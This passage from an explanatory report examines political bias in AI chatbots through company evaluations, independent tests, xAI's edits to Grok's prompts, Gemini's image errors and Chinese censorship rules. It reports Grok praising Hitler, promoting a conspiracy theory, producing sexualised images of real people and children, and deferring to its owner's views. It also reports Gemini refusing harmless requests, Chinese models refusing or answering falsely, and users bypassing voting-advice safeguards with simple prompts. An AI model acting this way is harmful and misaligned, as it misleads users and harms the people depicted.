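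Readers can fail to notice when an answer leaves out an argument, and they may mistake an unwelcome fact for slant. But partisan resentment can't easily explain why Democrats also saw a lean towards their own side.

### The companies grade themselves

OpenAI and Anthropic each published a test for political bias in late 2025. Each company wrote its own questions and definition of bias, and used one of its own models as the main grader.

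OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic had five versions, running from an emotionally charged liberal question through a neutral one to a charged conservative one. GPT-5 then graded the answers for five faults:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's slant
- expressing political opinions as the model's own
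- covering only one side when the user hadn't asked for that
- refusing a political question without good reason

The older models o3 and GPT-4o scored 0.138 and 0.107 on a scale from 0 to 1, where lower means less bias. OpenAI says GPT-5 reduced bias by about 30%. The overall score combines slant in both directions, so it doesn't show which party benefits. But OpenAI reported that charged liberal questions reduced its models' objectivity more than charged conservative ones did.

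OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show any sign of political bias. The rate among political responses could be much higher, because most conversations have nothing to do with politics. In a million responses, 0.01% is 100. Those 100 would be 1% of the political responses if 10,000 were political, and 10% if only 1,000 were. OpenAI did not say how many responses were political.

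Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) uses paired requests, which address Knight's complaint more directly. The company wrote 1,350 pairs on 150 topics, such as two requests about healthcare, one from a Democratic and one from a Republican point of view. The tasks included essays, stories, jokes and analysis. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged whether the two replies in a pair were equally helpful, detailed and well supported, whether they acknowledged opposing views, and whether the model refused. Refusal rates ranged from almost zero for Grok 4 to 9% for Meta's Llama 4. On even-handedness, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%.

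Anthropic did not rank its own models first, but it tested Claude with a system prompt calling for even-handedness and tested GPT-5 and Gemini without one. Anthropic acknowledges that system prompts can make an appreciable difference.

To check the grader, Anthropic had GPT-5 score a sample too. The two agreed on even-handedness 92% of the time, compared with 85% for human graders in a similar exercise. Agreement between two AI graders is weaker evidence than it looks, because both might have learned the same idea of balance. They disagreed most about Llama 4. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one reply sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. The reply Knight got about Vance was like this, so a grader that makes this error could have missed it.

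AI graders can also misjudge where the political middle is, and they err in different directions, so each grader needs to be checked. *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) found that models frequently labelled neutral news articles as left-leaning. A grader that did this would exaggerate a left lean. The classifier used in the study of training data made the opposite mistake on news articles. It recognised 75% of right-leaning articles but only 59% of left-leaning ones, and often called the rest neutral.

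Anthropic released its questions and grading instructions for others to use. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) uses the method to test whether a new kind of training makes a model more even-handed, but it does not independently check how the commercial chatbots rank.

### Independent tests in 2026

In June 2026, the Washington Post tested newer models with questions adapted from earlier work at Stanford and Dartmouth. Világgazdaság's *Nagy chatbot-teszt* (2026), an article in a Hungarian business newspaper, gives the method. The Post asked more than two dozen political questions, requested answers of 30 words with personalisation off, and had journalists judge whether each answer gave left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. The results come from The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*. They are set beside Anthropic's scores here,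 with the model tested in brackets:

| Developer | Even-handedness in Anthropic's test, November 2025 | Answers with only left-leaning arguments, Washington Post, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 97% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 7% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| xAI | 96% (Grok 4) | 40% (Grok 4.3) |
| Anthropic | 95% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 43% (Claude Opus 4.8) |
| OpenAI | 89% (GPT-5) | 80% (GPT-5.5) |
| Meta | 66% (Llama 4) | not tested |
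| DeepSeek | not tested | 70% (V4 Pro) |
| Gab | not tested | 50% (Arya) |

The four developers included in both tests rank in the same order on each, although the tests used different models and some of the gaps are too small to mean much. The two sets of numbers can look contradictory because the tests measure different things. Anthropic's test measures whether a model does equally good work for either side when told which side to take, while the Post's measures what a model says when it isn't assigned a side. A model can write equally good essays for and against the death penalty and still argue against it when a user asks about it.

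The Post's test has so few questions that a single answer moves a model's score by three or four points. Its 30-word limit leaves little room for balance, though Gemini still gave both sides 93% of the time. The Decoder objects that some right-leaning positions conflict with scientific consensus or human rights, so a one-sided answer may sometimes be correct.

For a study ahead of the 2026 midterm elections, the design studio Convovo asked models which candidate to vote for in nearly 500 races and told them not to "hedge, waffle, or list both sides". OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol chose the Democrat in 97% of its answers, and Grok 4.7 chose the Republican in 92%, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races*. Röttger and colleagues have criticised this kind of forced choice. OpenAI replied that its consumer app declines such requests, but Tapan Parikh, the Cornell professor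 who led the study, said that simple prompts bypassed the apps' safeguards and produced much the same choices.

Grok can give left-leaning arguments on many policy questions and still recommend Republicans. The Post tested an earlier version of Grok than Convovo did, and the two studies also asked about different things. Convovo let the models search the web, and they searched differently. A Christian conservative voter guide appeared in 39% of Grok's answers, while ChatGPT more often looked up the Democratic candidate and sometimes overlooked the Republican. OpenAI's own evaluation excluded behaviour tied to web search, so it could not have detected this kind of lean.

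The Princeton audit comes closest to measuring what voters saw. Before the midterms, 160 people in five states with competitive Senate races sent questions through their own ChatGPT accounts, and 167 did so about a week after the vote. Each person sent every question four times, twice with memory on and twice with it off, so the researchers could separate the effect of memory from random variation between answers. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 rated each answer from −3 (favouring the Democratic side) to +3 (favouring the Republican side).

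Answers to a set of news questions repeated in both rounds averaged −0.93 in one round and −0.92 in the other, a clear but moderate lean towards the Democrats. ChatGPT rarely recommended a candidate when users asked whom to vote for. It did so in 2 of 576 answers before the election and in 34 of 616 afterwards, when users asked whom they should have voted for. Most of the later recommendations were for Democrats. Memory also moved answers slightly towards each user's own party, although after the election this effect could have been chance (p = 0.07). According to CITP Blog, the researchers couldn't tell whether the voting advice changed because the election was over or because the question was in the past tense.

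### Where the lean arises

One possible source of political lean is the text that models learn from. In the study of training data, left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in all four pre-training collections, by ratios from 1.66 to 1 to 2.55 to 1. Olmo 3's two post-training collections had a smaller share of political material, but the imbalance was larger, at about 6 to 1 in the example conversations and 4.46 to 1 in the comparisons used for DPO.

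The researchers then compared the positions in each collection with those of the model trained on it across eight policy areas, and found an average correlation of 0.88. For Olmo 3, the correlation was already above 0.9 in the base model and rose only a little after post-training. This suggests that much of the lean was present before any annotator or harm rule could affect it.

But *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* cannot show that the text caused the lean, as the researchers acknowledge. The political positions in the four pre-training collections were also very similar, with an average correlation of 0.96, so a model would match a collection it had never seen about as well as the one it was trained on. A better test would be to train the same model on text with different mixes of political views.

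Other evidence suggests that post-training accounts for more of the lean. Santurkar and colleagues found that base models were more right-leaning and moved left with further training. *Benchmarking Gender and Political Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) summarises several studies in which models trained to follow instructions leaned further left than their base models. These findings match those for Olmo 3 on the effect of post-training but differ on where models start. Base models answer political questions erratically, so their initial lean is hard to measure.

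Annotators' choices may contribute to models' political lean. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) tested three public reward models trained on ordinary human preferences, using 13,855 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements on the same topics. All three models gave the left-leaning statements higher scores on average. But reward models are built on pre-trained models, so some of their lean may come from the pre-training text.

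Most of the evidence that harm rules lean politically is anecdotal. A columnist in The Blaze complained that Claude would not help with branding for an event run by the Heartland Institute, which disputes mainstream climate science. Fox News reported that when the author Wynton Hall asked Gemini which senators had made statements that violated its hate-speech policies, it named several Republicans and no Democrats. Google replied that Gemini's responses are not always perfect and that surveys rank it among the least biased models.

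A rule can fall more heavily on one party because that party's politicians break it more often, because the rule defines harm in a partisan way, or because the model misreads it. Hall's result fits any of these explanations. To tell them apart, a researcher could give the model identical statements with the speaker's party switched. If the verdict changed with the party label, the model would be misapplying the rule; otherwise, the dispute would be about the rule itself.

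### Do facts lean left?

Perhaps models lean left because they are trained to be accurate and the evidence on some questions favours the left. Fulay and colleagues tested a version of this idea by training reward models to prefer true statements to false ones, without using human preferences. They used four collections of facts and falsehoods, including science questions and claims based on Wikipedia, removed the political material they found, and trained models of three sizes on each collection. In 11 of the 12 combinations, the models gave left-leaning political statements higher average scores than right-leaning ones, and larger models usually leaned further left.

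This result does not show that the truth is left-wing. All the reward models started from Pythia, a family of base models trained on one of the collections in the later study of training data. In that collection, left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by 2.55 to 1, so the lean may have been present before the truth training began. GPT-3.5 wrote the political statements, and it may have made one side's sound more like textbook facts. Fulay and colleagues checked whether simple word patterns could explain the lean and found that they probably did for only one of the four collections.

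The pattern across topics also fits poorly with the accuracy explanation. If facts produced the lean, it should be largest on subjects such as climate change, where one side more often disputes the science. In Fulay and colleagues' regression, the truth-trained models' preference for the left-leaning statement was more than three times as large on labour unions as on climate change. On taxes and the death penalty, the models preferred the right-leaning statement. Whether workers should have stronger unions depends partly on evidence about wages and jobs, but also on whose interests matter more. The researchers do not settle what causes the lean.

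Accuracy is still a good defence of some one-sided answers. A model that gave equal time to the view that human activity has no effect on the climate would be more balanced but less accurate. That defence doesn't cover questions such as whether to have a carbon tax or the death penalty. In the Post's test, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek's model both argued against the death penalty, although most Americans have supported it for decades. Facts about deterrence and wrongful convictions matter to that debate but don't settle it.

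Both companies try to write this distinction into their standards. OpenAI penalises one-sided coverage only where "multiple, legitimate viewpoints exist", and Anthropic wants Claude to present several perspectives where there is no "empirical or moral consensus". But if a company's staff mostly agreed, they could mistake their own consensus for everyone's, and the company's grader would then score one-sided answers as fair.

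### Lean and intention

None of these tests measures what a company intended. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall say in Fox Business' *AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds* that they studied how users perceive models, not the companies' motives.

Some of the evidence suggests that companies don't intend their models to lean left. Gab, a right-wing social media company, says it built Arya on "Christian values and conservative principles", yet half of Arya's answers to the Post contained only left-leaning arguments, which Gab presumably didn't intend. Anthropic has published traits on which it has trained Claude since early 2024, including answering so that nobody could identify it as either conservative or liberal. If a company publishes such a goal and its models still lean left, it is at least as likely that the training fell short as that the company was insincere.

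AI companies have known for some time that their models lean politically, so they have less of an excuse for leaving the lean in place. Meta said in April 2025 that the leading models lean left, as The New Republic notes. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall found that a simple instruction to be neutral made answers look significantly less slanted, particularly to Republicans, and Gemini's results suggest that a leading model can present both sides most of the time. OpenAI may have good reasons not to make every answer a list of opposing arguments, but keeping the default is partly a choice once the company can measure it and easily change it.

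Deliberate steering would leave different evidence from a general lean, such as an internal instruction or a sudden change on one subject but not others. In the Post's test, Grok gave only right-leaning arguments on transgender rights, although it leaned left more often than right overall. That answer matched Musk's public position, and The Decoder took it as a sign that somebody had intervened.

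## When a company or its owner changes the line: Gemini and Grok

Google and xAI have both altered a model in ways that users quickly noticed, and both then explained part of what they had done.

### Gemini's pictures of people

In early February 2024, Google let its Gemini app make pictures of people. Users soon shared images of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and Gizmodo (2024) reported that the app also seemed to refuse to draw white people. Google turned the feature off on 22 February. The next day, in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Google senior vice president Raghavan (2024) blamed two separate failures.

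Google had tuned the app to show a range of people, since someone who asks for football players or a person walking a dog may not want to see only one ethnicity. The tuning didn't account for requests where a range would be wrong, such as one for German soldiers in 1943, where varying the ethnicity produces false history. Raghavan wrote that the model had also become "way more cautious than we intended" and was rejecting harmless requests as sensitive. He said a user who asks for a white veterinarian with a dog should get that image. He didn't say whether the tuning consisted of extra training or of instructions added to users' requests, so his account doesn't show at which stage Google made the mistake.

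Critics had reasons to see politics in this. The errors mostly went one way, and Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'* described the pictures as "often downplaying or even ignoring White people". Google also couldn't defend the pictures as accurate, because they were wrong. Raghavan described the diversity tuning together with the measures against violent and sexually explicit images, so deciding how to represent ethnic groups was part of the same work as ordinary safety rules. Conservatives had been alleging something close to this about AI safety in general.

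It is hard to believe that anyone at Google wanted Gemini to draw Black Nazis, and the pictures embarrassed the company with almost everyone. They are much better evidence that Google tried to show a range of people without thinking through the exceptions than that it planned to falsify history. Showing a range of people was still a choice. If a user asks for a doctor without giving other details, the model could follow its training images, the population of the user's country or the population of the world, and none of these is neutral. Google's choice was reasonable for requests such as a picture of a dog walker, and it would have attracted much less anger if the company had told users about it.

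### Musk's complaints and Grok's answers

Elon Musk accused OpenAI of building "woke AI" and offered Grok as an alternative that would give unfiltered answers, Fortune (2025) reported. But in February 2025, after Grok named Musk and Donald Trump as leading sources of misinformation on X, Musk's social network, somebody at xAI added an instruction to Grok's system prompt to protect them from the accusation. xAI blamed an employee who had previously worked at OpenAI and removed the instruction.

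Grok's answers did not fully return to what they had been. According to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025), in tests in April Grok no longer repeated its criticism of the two men, although xAI said the prompt had stayed the same. The Decoder suspects further training or another hidden control. Grok also searches the web, and coverage of the affair may have changed what it found, so the tests can't establish the cause.

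On 14 May, Grok began telling users about "white genocide" in South Africa, a far-right conspiracy theory that Musk has repeatedly promoted. It raised the subject in reply to a picture of a dog and a question about a baseball player's performance. When users complained, it apologised and returned to the subject. xAI said someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's prompt at about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time. According to Gizmodo, the change directed Grok "to provide a specific response on a political topic". xAI restored the old prompt, started publishing its system prompts and promised stricter reviews and round-the-clock monitoring.

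The instruction may also have affected Grok's answers about the Holocaust. On 15 May, Grok's output cast doubt on the figure of six million Jews killed. The Decoder suggests that an instruction to distrust "mainstream narratives" about South Africa also affected these answers, probably by accident. However, Grok itself generated the supposed text of that instruction, and xAI didn't confirm the connection. By 21 May, Grok's answers on both subjects again relied on mainstream academic sources.

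If xAI's explanations are true, a single employee twice changed the political output of a widely used chatbot without anyone else's approval. That would clear Musk of ordering the edits but do little to reassure users.

Musk made other changes openly. WVPE's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025) recounts that when Grok answered that the greatest threat to Western civilisation was "misinformation and disinformation", Musk said he would "fix that by morning". The new answer was low fertility rates, one of Musk's own concerns. A neutral model might have set out several possible threats instead of giving its owner's opinion, though Musk's supporters could fairly say that the first answer was political too.

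In June, an X user complained about Grok's claim that right-wing violence in America "tends to be more deadly". Several studies supported the claim, but Musk accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" and promised a fix. On 6 July, xAI told Grok to give "politically incorrect" answers. The New York Times then tested different versions of the prompt by asking whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. Grok declined to answer "without neutral statistics" under the May prompt, but under the July prompt it answered that the left was associated with more violent incidents. The new answer favored Musk's side, though it does not strictly contradict the claim he disliked, because that claim was about deaths rather than incidents.

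### The July posts

xAI's new prompt also told Grok to assume that viewpoints from the media were biased. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Users accuse Elon Musk’s Grok of a rightward tilt*, reported that the chatbot had called electing more Democrats "detrimental" and cited the conservative Heritage Foundation. Then, on 8 July, Grok praised Adolf Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic remarks on X.

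xAI traced the posts to a software update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July. In the company's account, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports, the update accidentally brought back a set of outdated instructions and was live for 16 hours. Musk said that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts".

xAI's engineers then took instructions out and varied them to find which ones were responsible. The programmer Willison (2025) reproduced the results on his blog. xAI blamed three lines:

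- Grok should tell it like it is and not be afraid to offend people who are politically correct.
- It should understand the "tone, context and language" of a post and reflect them in its reply.
- It should reply like a human, be engaging and avoid repeating what the post had already said.

Only the line about offending people relates to politics. The other two could appear in a customer service bot's instructions. A reviewer checking all three for political bias would probably have worried only about the line on offending people. But Grok was answering in public threads, some of them hateful, and the instruction to match their tone led it to join in. xAI concluded that Grok had put being engaging ahead of its "core values".

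This account comes from the company that caused the problem, and outsiders couldn't repeat the experiment. After the February edit, the xAI engineer Igor Babuschkin had said that "users should be able to see what it is we're asking Grok to do", and after the May incident xAI announced that it would publish its prompts. But Willison found that the line about political correctness did not appear in the history of the published versions, so in July users could not see everything Grok was being asked to do. The line may have been older than the published history, since xAI called the instructions outdated. In that case, publishing the current prompt is not enough if old ones can return through a software error.

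Musk spent several hours trying to fix the problem through the system prompt. In a post reproduced by Maginative (2025), he wrote that it was "surprisingly hard" to avoid both "woke" answers and "mechahitler", because there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". He hoped a new base model would do better. The evidence that political lean begins in the training text partly supports his complaint, though some of what he called garbage was material that disagreed with him.

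### What the instructions changed

The New York Times' analysis is the best evidence on how far these edits moved Grok. Through the developer interface, reporters asked Grok 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, under the different system prompts xAI had used over time. This largely isolates the effect of the prompts, because the reporters did not have to compare answers from different months.

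By 11 July, the updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the questions, especially those about government and the economy. But FlowingData (2025) notes that answers to about a third of the questions, roughly 14 of 41, had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination. On those questions, xAI apparently got the opposite of what Musk wanted. The Decoder's headline, *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers to the right*, is accurate about the overall direction but overstates how much control xAI had.

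Grok's answers could change within days. On 8 July, it said that there were "potentially infinite" genders. By 11 July, after xAI had told it not to "blindly trust" secondary sources such as the mainstream media, Grok called that idea "subjective fluff" and said there were two. On 15 July, xAI restored an earlier prompt that allowed "politically incorrect" answers.

The Times also tested a version of Grok that xAI sold to businesses without these instructions, and found its answers much more neutral, similar to those of ChatGPT or Gemini. The Decoder concludes that the public Grok's slant was a deliberate editorial choice. The comparison supports this conclusion. But most tests find that ChatGPT leans left, so "neutral" may only mean that the business version was similar to its competitors.

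Prompts were probably not the only influence on Grok. In Scientific American's *Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot Has Started Reciting Climate Denial Talking Points*, the climate scientist Andrew Dessler said the third version of Grok promoted fringe views in a way that earlier versions had not. Grok attributed this to xAI's efforts to make it "politically neutral". A chatbot's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence, but Dessler's comparison of the versions doesn't rely on it. If neutrality means giving more weight to whatever the mainstream rejects, some of Grok's answers will be false, and deciding how much weight to give those views is still a political choice.

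xAI also limited what its users could get. One revised prompt, which The Decoder quotes, let Grok ignore a user's demand for a partisan reply to a subjective political question and pursue a "truth-seeking, non-partisan viewpoint" instead. This may be a sensible rule, but it is also the company overriding the user, much as ChatGPT does when it declines to polish a political endorsement.

### A model that looked up its owner

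The next version, Grok 4, sometimes consulted Musk's opinions, apparently without being told to. When the news agency AFP asked whether humans should colonise Mars, Grok first looked up Musk's latest posts on the subject and gave his view as its main answer. The researcher Jeremy Howard asked it to say in one word whether it supported Israel or Palestine, and it again reviewed Musk's posts first, according to the AFP report on SpaceDaily.

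xAI's explanation was that Grok, when asked what it thought, reasoned that an AI has no opinions but that it was made by xAI, and so searched for what the company or Musk had said. xAI added an instruction that answers must come from Grok's "independent analysis" and not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. Willison linked to the published change.

If this explanation is right, an owner can influence a model's politics without giving an order. Musk had written a lot in public, Grok could search for it, and nobody had told it not to. But when Musk promised to fix a particular answer and the answer changed, he almost certainly intended the change. An outsider who saw only the final answers could not tell the two cases apart.

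Nor did Musk get a consistently conservative model, judging by Grok's mixed results in the 2026 tests described earlier.

### Sexualised pictures of real people

The dispute over Grok's pictures concerned limits that xAI had left out. Just before Christmas 2025, xAI added an "edit image" button that let users alter any picture on X, according to Antena 3's *UE interzice aplicațiile care „dezbracă” oameni*. People used it to undress women and children in photographs, and Grok posted many of the results publicly.

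Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok* (2026) reports on a study by the research group AI Forensics of 50,000 posts mentioning Grok from the week after Christmas. More than half of the pictures the group examined showed people in "minimal attire". Of these, 81% showed people who presented as women and 2% people who seemed to be 18 or younger. The 2% is approximate because an AI model estimated the ages. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites the Center for Countering Digital Hate for a total of at least 23,000 child sexual abuse images.

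Basic safeguards would have made Grok refuse to undress real people without their consent or to produce any sexualised picture of a child. Vergnolle, a researcher who has studied X's legal duties, argues that xAI either removed such safeguards or never built them, for the sake of speed, edginess and market value. She cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had two or three members for most of 2025. By the end of that year, the chatbot had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users. None of X's three annual reports on risks to its users mentioned Grok, and one classed the spread of child abuse material as a "low risk item".

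On 9 January 2026, X limited the Grok account's picture replies to paying subscribers, and on 14 January xAI said it would stop X users from editing images to show real people in revealing clothing. For a time, users could still make such images in other ways, including through Grok's separate app. Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines blocked Grok that month and restored access within weeks. The European Commission opened an investigation on 26 January that was still under way when Vergnolle wrote in December.

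Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, opened an investigation into X on 12 January. In February, it explained that the Online Safety Act covers material that users share with each other, but generally not a picture that a chatbot makes for one person without searching the internet, unless the picture is pornographic (Ofcom, 2026). Ofcom could therefore investigate an illegal picture that Grok posted on X, but not the creation of the same picture in the separate Grok app.

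By October, Ofcom had narrowed the case to illegal content and had not issued even a provisional finding, according to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). The EU passed a more direct rule. From 2 December 2026, it banned AI systems that generate child abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, as The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports.

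### Is that censorship?

Musk said that the British government wanted "any excuse for censorship". *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes* (Mann, 2026) reports Ofcom's published position that it "is not a censor" because it doesn't tell platforms which posts or accounts to remove. Platforms decide what is illegal, and Ofcom judges whether they have taken adequate steps.

That reply is weaker than it sounds, because a regulator that can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue can influence what the company removes without naming individual posts, and a cautious company may remove too much. Ofcom can also ask a court to make internet providers block a site. It says the law sets a high bar for this and acknowledges the possible effect on freedom of expression. Blocking X would have cut British users off from much lawful political speech, so Musk's charge was stronger against that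 proposal than against the investigation.

A better answer is that the rules on these pictures don't depend on anyone's ideas. A fake nude harms the woman it shows whatever her politics or the user's, and she never agreed to appear in it, so forbidding it is censorship only in Wang and Göksel's wide sense. Some edits are less clear, such as a rude cartoon of a minister in swimming trunks. AI Forensics found that about a third of the public figures in its sample were politicians. Political satire deserves protection, but people can make it without a tool that removes strangers' clothes in photos.

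Ofcom's powers also cover material that involves real disputes over ideas. In October it warned X about its handling of illegal hate and terrorist content (The News International, *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content*, 2026). Musk's complaint deserves more attention here, because deciding what counts as hate requires judging what someone meant.

### Did exposure and competition correct the errors?

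One reply to all these cases is that the system worked. Users and reporters noticed something wrong, the company suffered for it, and the company fixed it without a new law. The record partly supports this:

| Case | Where the problem arose | What gave it away | How soon the company acted | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini's pictures, February 2024 | Tuning of the picture feature | Absurd pictures | About three weeks after launch | No pictures of people until Google could improve them |
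| Grok on Musk and Trump, February 2025 | System prompt | An instruction that users could read | Soon after users objected | Softer answers in April |
| "White genocide", May 2025 | System prompt | Replies on the wrong subject | Within about two days | No public name for the person responsible |
| Antisemitic posts, July 2025 | Outdated instructions in the software | Praise of Hitler | 16 hours | Permission for "politically incorrect" answers, restored on 15 July |
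| Grok 4 and Musk's opinions, July 2025 | The model's own reasoning and searches | Search steps that users could see | About a week | No public test of whether the fix held |
| Undressed pictures, from December 2025 | A new feature with too few limits | Public replies on X | First limits after about two weeks | Sexualised pictures of famous women, which Wired still found on Grok in June 2026 |

People noticed the changes fastest when the output was ridiculous or vile. Anyone could see, without a benchmark, that a lecture on South Africa didn't belong under a picture of a dog. The softened answers about Musk and Trump were much harder to notice, and the Times needed a set of old prompts and 41 questions to measure the shift in July. A company that wanted to influence opinion quietly would avoid the obvious mistakes that made these cases famous.

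Public complaints can also make a model less accurate. Studies supported Grok's statement about deadly right-wing violence, but Musk promised to change it because a user complained. That user saw this as public exposure correcting a biased model. Whether a complaint improves a model depends on how the company checks the complaint, and responding to whichever critic has the owner's attention does little to check it.

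The evidence on competition is mixed as well. Google had a strong commercial reason to fix Gemini, and in later tests Americans rated its models among the most neutral, though nobody has shown that fear of losing customers was the cause. People who disliked Grok's politics could use another chatbot. But a company can also compete by offering what its rivals refuse to offer, and xAI advertised a "spicy" mode for its video generator. Switching to Gemini could not protect the women and children in the altered photographs, most of whom were not choosing between chatbots.

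## How state censorship reaches models at home and abroad

A user who dislikes one company's chatbot can switch to another, but a government can give orders to every developer in its territory. It can also affect models that foreign companies build, because controlling the press changes the text those companies collect for training. Most of the evidence on both kinds of influence comes from China.

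### China's rules for developers

The Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which took effect on 15 August 2023, apply to anyone who offers generative AI to the public in mainland China. A service must uphold "Core Socialist Values" and must not produce content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity. The same article forbids obscenity, ethnic discrimination and violations of privacy, so a company that follows it will treat some criticism of the state as another kind of harmful content.

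The Measures cover most of the stages where a developer can control a model. Developers must use lawful training data and give annotators rules that comply with the Measures. If they discover illegal output, they must stop it, correct the model and report it to the authorities. If a service can influence public opinion, its developer must also complete a security assessment and register the algorithm. Pan and Xu write that companies must do this before release, and that 238 services completed the filing in 2024. The internet regulator ran a campaign against misuse of AI from April to July 2025. It reported that the company BaiChuan had stopped using questionable data sources, and that others had become better at blocking politically sensitive and pornographic content.

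A national standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), turns these duties into tests. Since 1 November 2025 it has told developers to:

- reject any website or dataset if more than 5% of its content is "illegal and unhealthy", and filter everything else before training
- train and examine annotators, and have a second person approve every label meant to make the model safer
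- ensure that at least 90% of sampled answers contain none of 31 listed risks
- refuse questions that are obviously extreme or obviously meant to draw out illegal content, and answer all others.

The standard also suggests keeping a bank of questions that provoke risky answers, and retesting the model on them after every update. It grew out of a technical document from early 2024, which SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, describes as the yardstick for the security assessment. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has translated that document, which has separate sections on a keyword library, a bank of test questions and a set of questions for testing refusals. Tech Jacks Solutions, a secondary source, gives minimums of 10,000 keywords and 2,000 test questions for the 2025 standard, and lists it as recommended, not mandatory. The standard's English translators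 doubt that regulators can enforce the stricter parts, because Chinese developers compete so fiercely.

A model that refused everything would pass the 90% test, because a refusal contains nothing forbidden. The instruction to answer all other questions rules this out. Researchers who study over-refusal want something similar, but Ball and Hackemann warned that precision also benefits censors.

DeepSeek, Baidu and Alibaba's cloud company helped draft the standard, along with universities and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. Its title contains the word *ānquán*, which means both "safety" and "security". China's safety rules for chatbots openly include political control, although the standard also covers copyright, personal data and hidden flaws in software. Critics elsewhere who say that "AI safety" is a polite name for political control usually have to argue from motives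 or side effects.

### What Chinese models refuse to answer

In a study published in PNAS Nexus in February 2026, Pan and Xu compared four models from China with five from the United States. They wrote 145 questions about Chinese politics, drawing the subjects from Human Rights Watch reports, Wikipedia pages that China had blocked individually, and events that censors had removed from social media. They asked each model every question in 100 separate conversations, and did so in both Chinese and English for most of the models.

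| Model | Year | Country | Refusals when asked in Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| BaiChuan | 2023 | China | 60% |
| DeepSeek | 2025 | China | about 36% |
| Ernie Bot | 2023 | China | 32% |
| ChatGLM | 2023 | China | 10% |
| Llama 2, "uncensored" version | 2023 | United States | 2.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 2023 | United States | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 2025 | United States | 0% |

The other two American models, GPT-4 and the standard Llama 2, fell between 0% and 2.8%.

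Some answers were worse than refusals because they were false or misleading. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology. Another, asked about internet censorship, did not mention the blocking system and wrote that the government manages the internet "in accordance with the law". About 22% of DeepSeek's responses were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models. BaiChuan and ChatGLM, at about 8%, were within the American models' range, so the evidence on accuracy is weaker than the evidence on refusals.

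All the models refused more often in Chinese than in English, but the gap between languages was much smaller than the gap between Chinese and American models. If the Chinese models refused because they learned from Chinese text, which decades of censorship have altered, the language gap should be large. The American models could also answer in Chinese, and they refused almost nothing. Censored text can leave a model ignorant or one-sided, but it is less obvious why it would teach a model to apologise and decline.

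Pan and Xu also looked separately at 30 subjects that people in China can discuss more freely, and found a much smaller gap between the two groups of models. If the Chinese models were less capable, or if their customers wanted more cautious products, a similar gap should have appeared on those subjects too.

ChatGLM refused least of the four Chinese models and was the only one whose tested version predated the Measures. That fits the theory that the rules caused the refusals, but ChatGLM was developed at a university, which may also explain its lower refusal rate. Pan and Xu stress that their study is observational and doesn't prove that regulation was the cause. Three of the four models date from 2023, and all the results come from the interface for software developers. In manual tests, the researchers also saw services end and delete whole conversations.

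The Measures exempt developers who don't offer their models to the mainland public, so a Chinese company could in principle make an uncensored version for export. The companies in this study do not seem to have done so for people who ask in English. A foreign firm that builds on one of these models can therefore unknowingly pass the restrictions on to its users. A travel company, for example, would be unlikely to test whether a model answers questions about the Great Wall, but DeepSeek refused when Pan and Xu asked it for travel advice about the Mutianyu section, possibly because nearby rock inscriptions praise Mao Zedong.

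### Control of the press

A government can also influence models that it has no power to regulate. Waight, Yang and colleagues, in *State media control influences large language models*, published in Nature in May 2026, argue that state media already affects American models through their training text. They make the case in six studies:

| Study | What the researchers did | What they found | What kind of evidence it is |
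|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Compared 189 million Chinese documents in a public training collection with articles the state had written or selected | 1.64% shared long passages with them | Descriptive |
| 2 | Gave commercial models the first half of phrases typical of state media | The models completed 3% to almost 10% of the phrases | Indirect evidence about secret training data |
| 3 | Trained an open model further on different kinds of Chinese text | State-scripted news made its answers most favourable to the government | Causal, for that model |
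| 4 | Asked commercial models the same questions in Chinese and English | The Chinese answers were more favourable to China | Causal for the language of the question, not for state media |
| 5 | Repeated this with questions from real users | The same pattern | As in study 4 |
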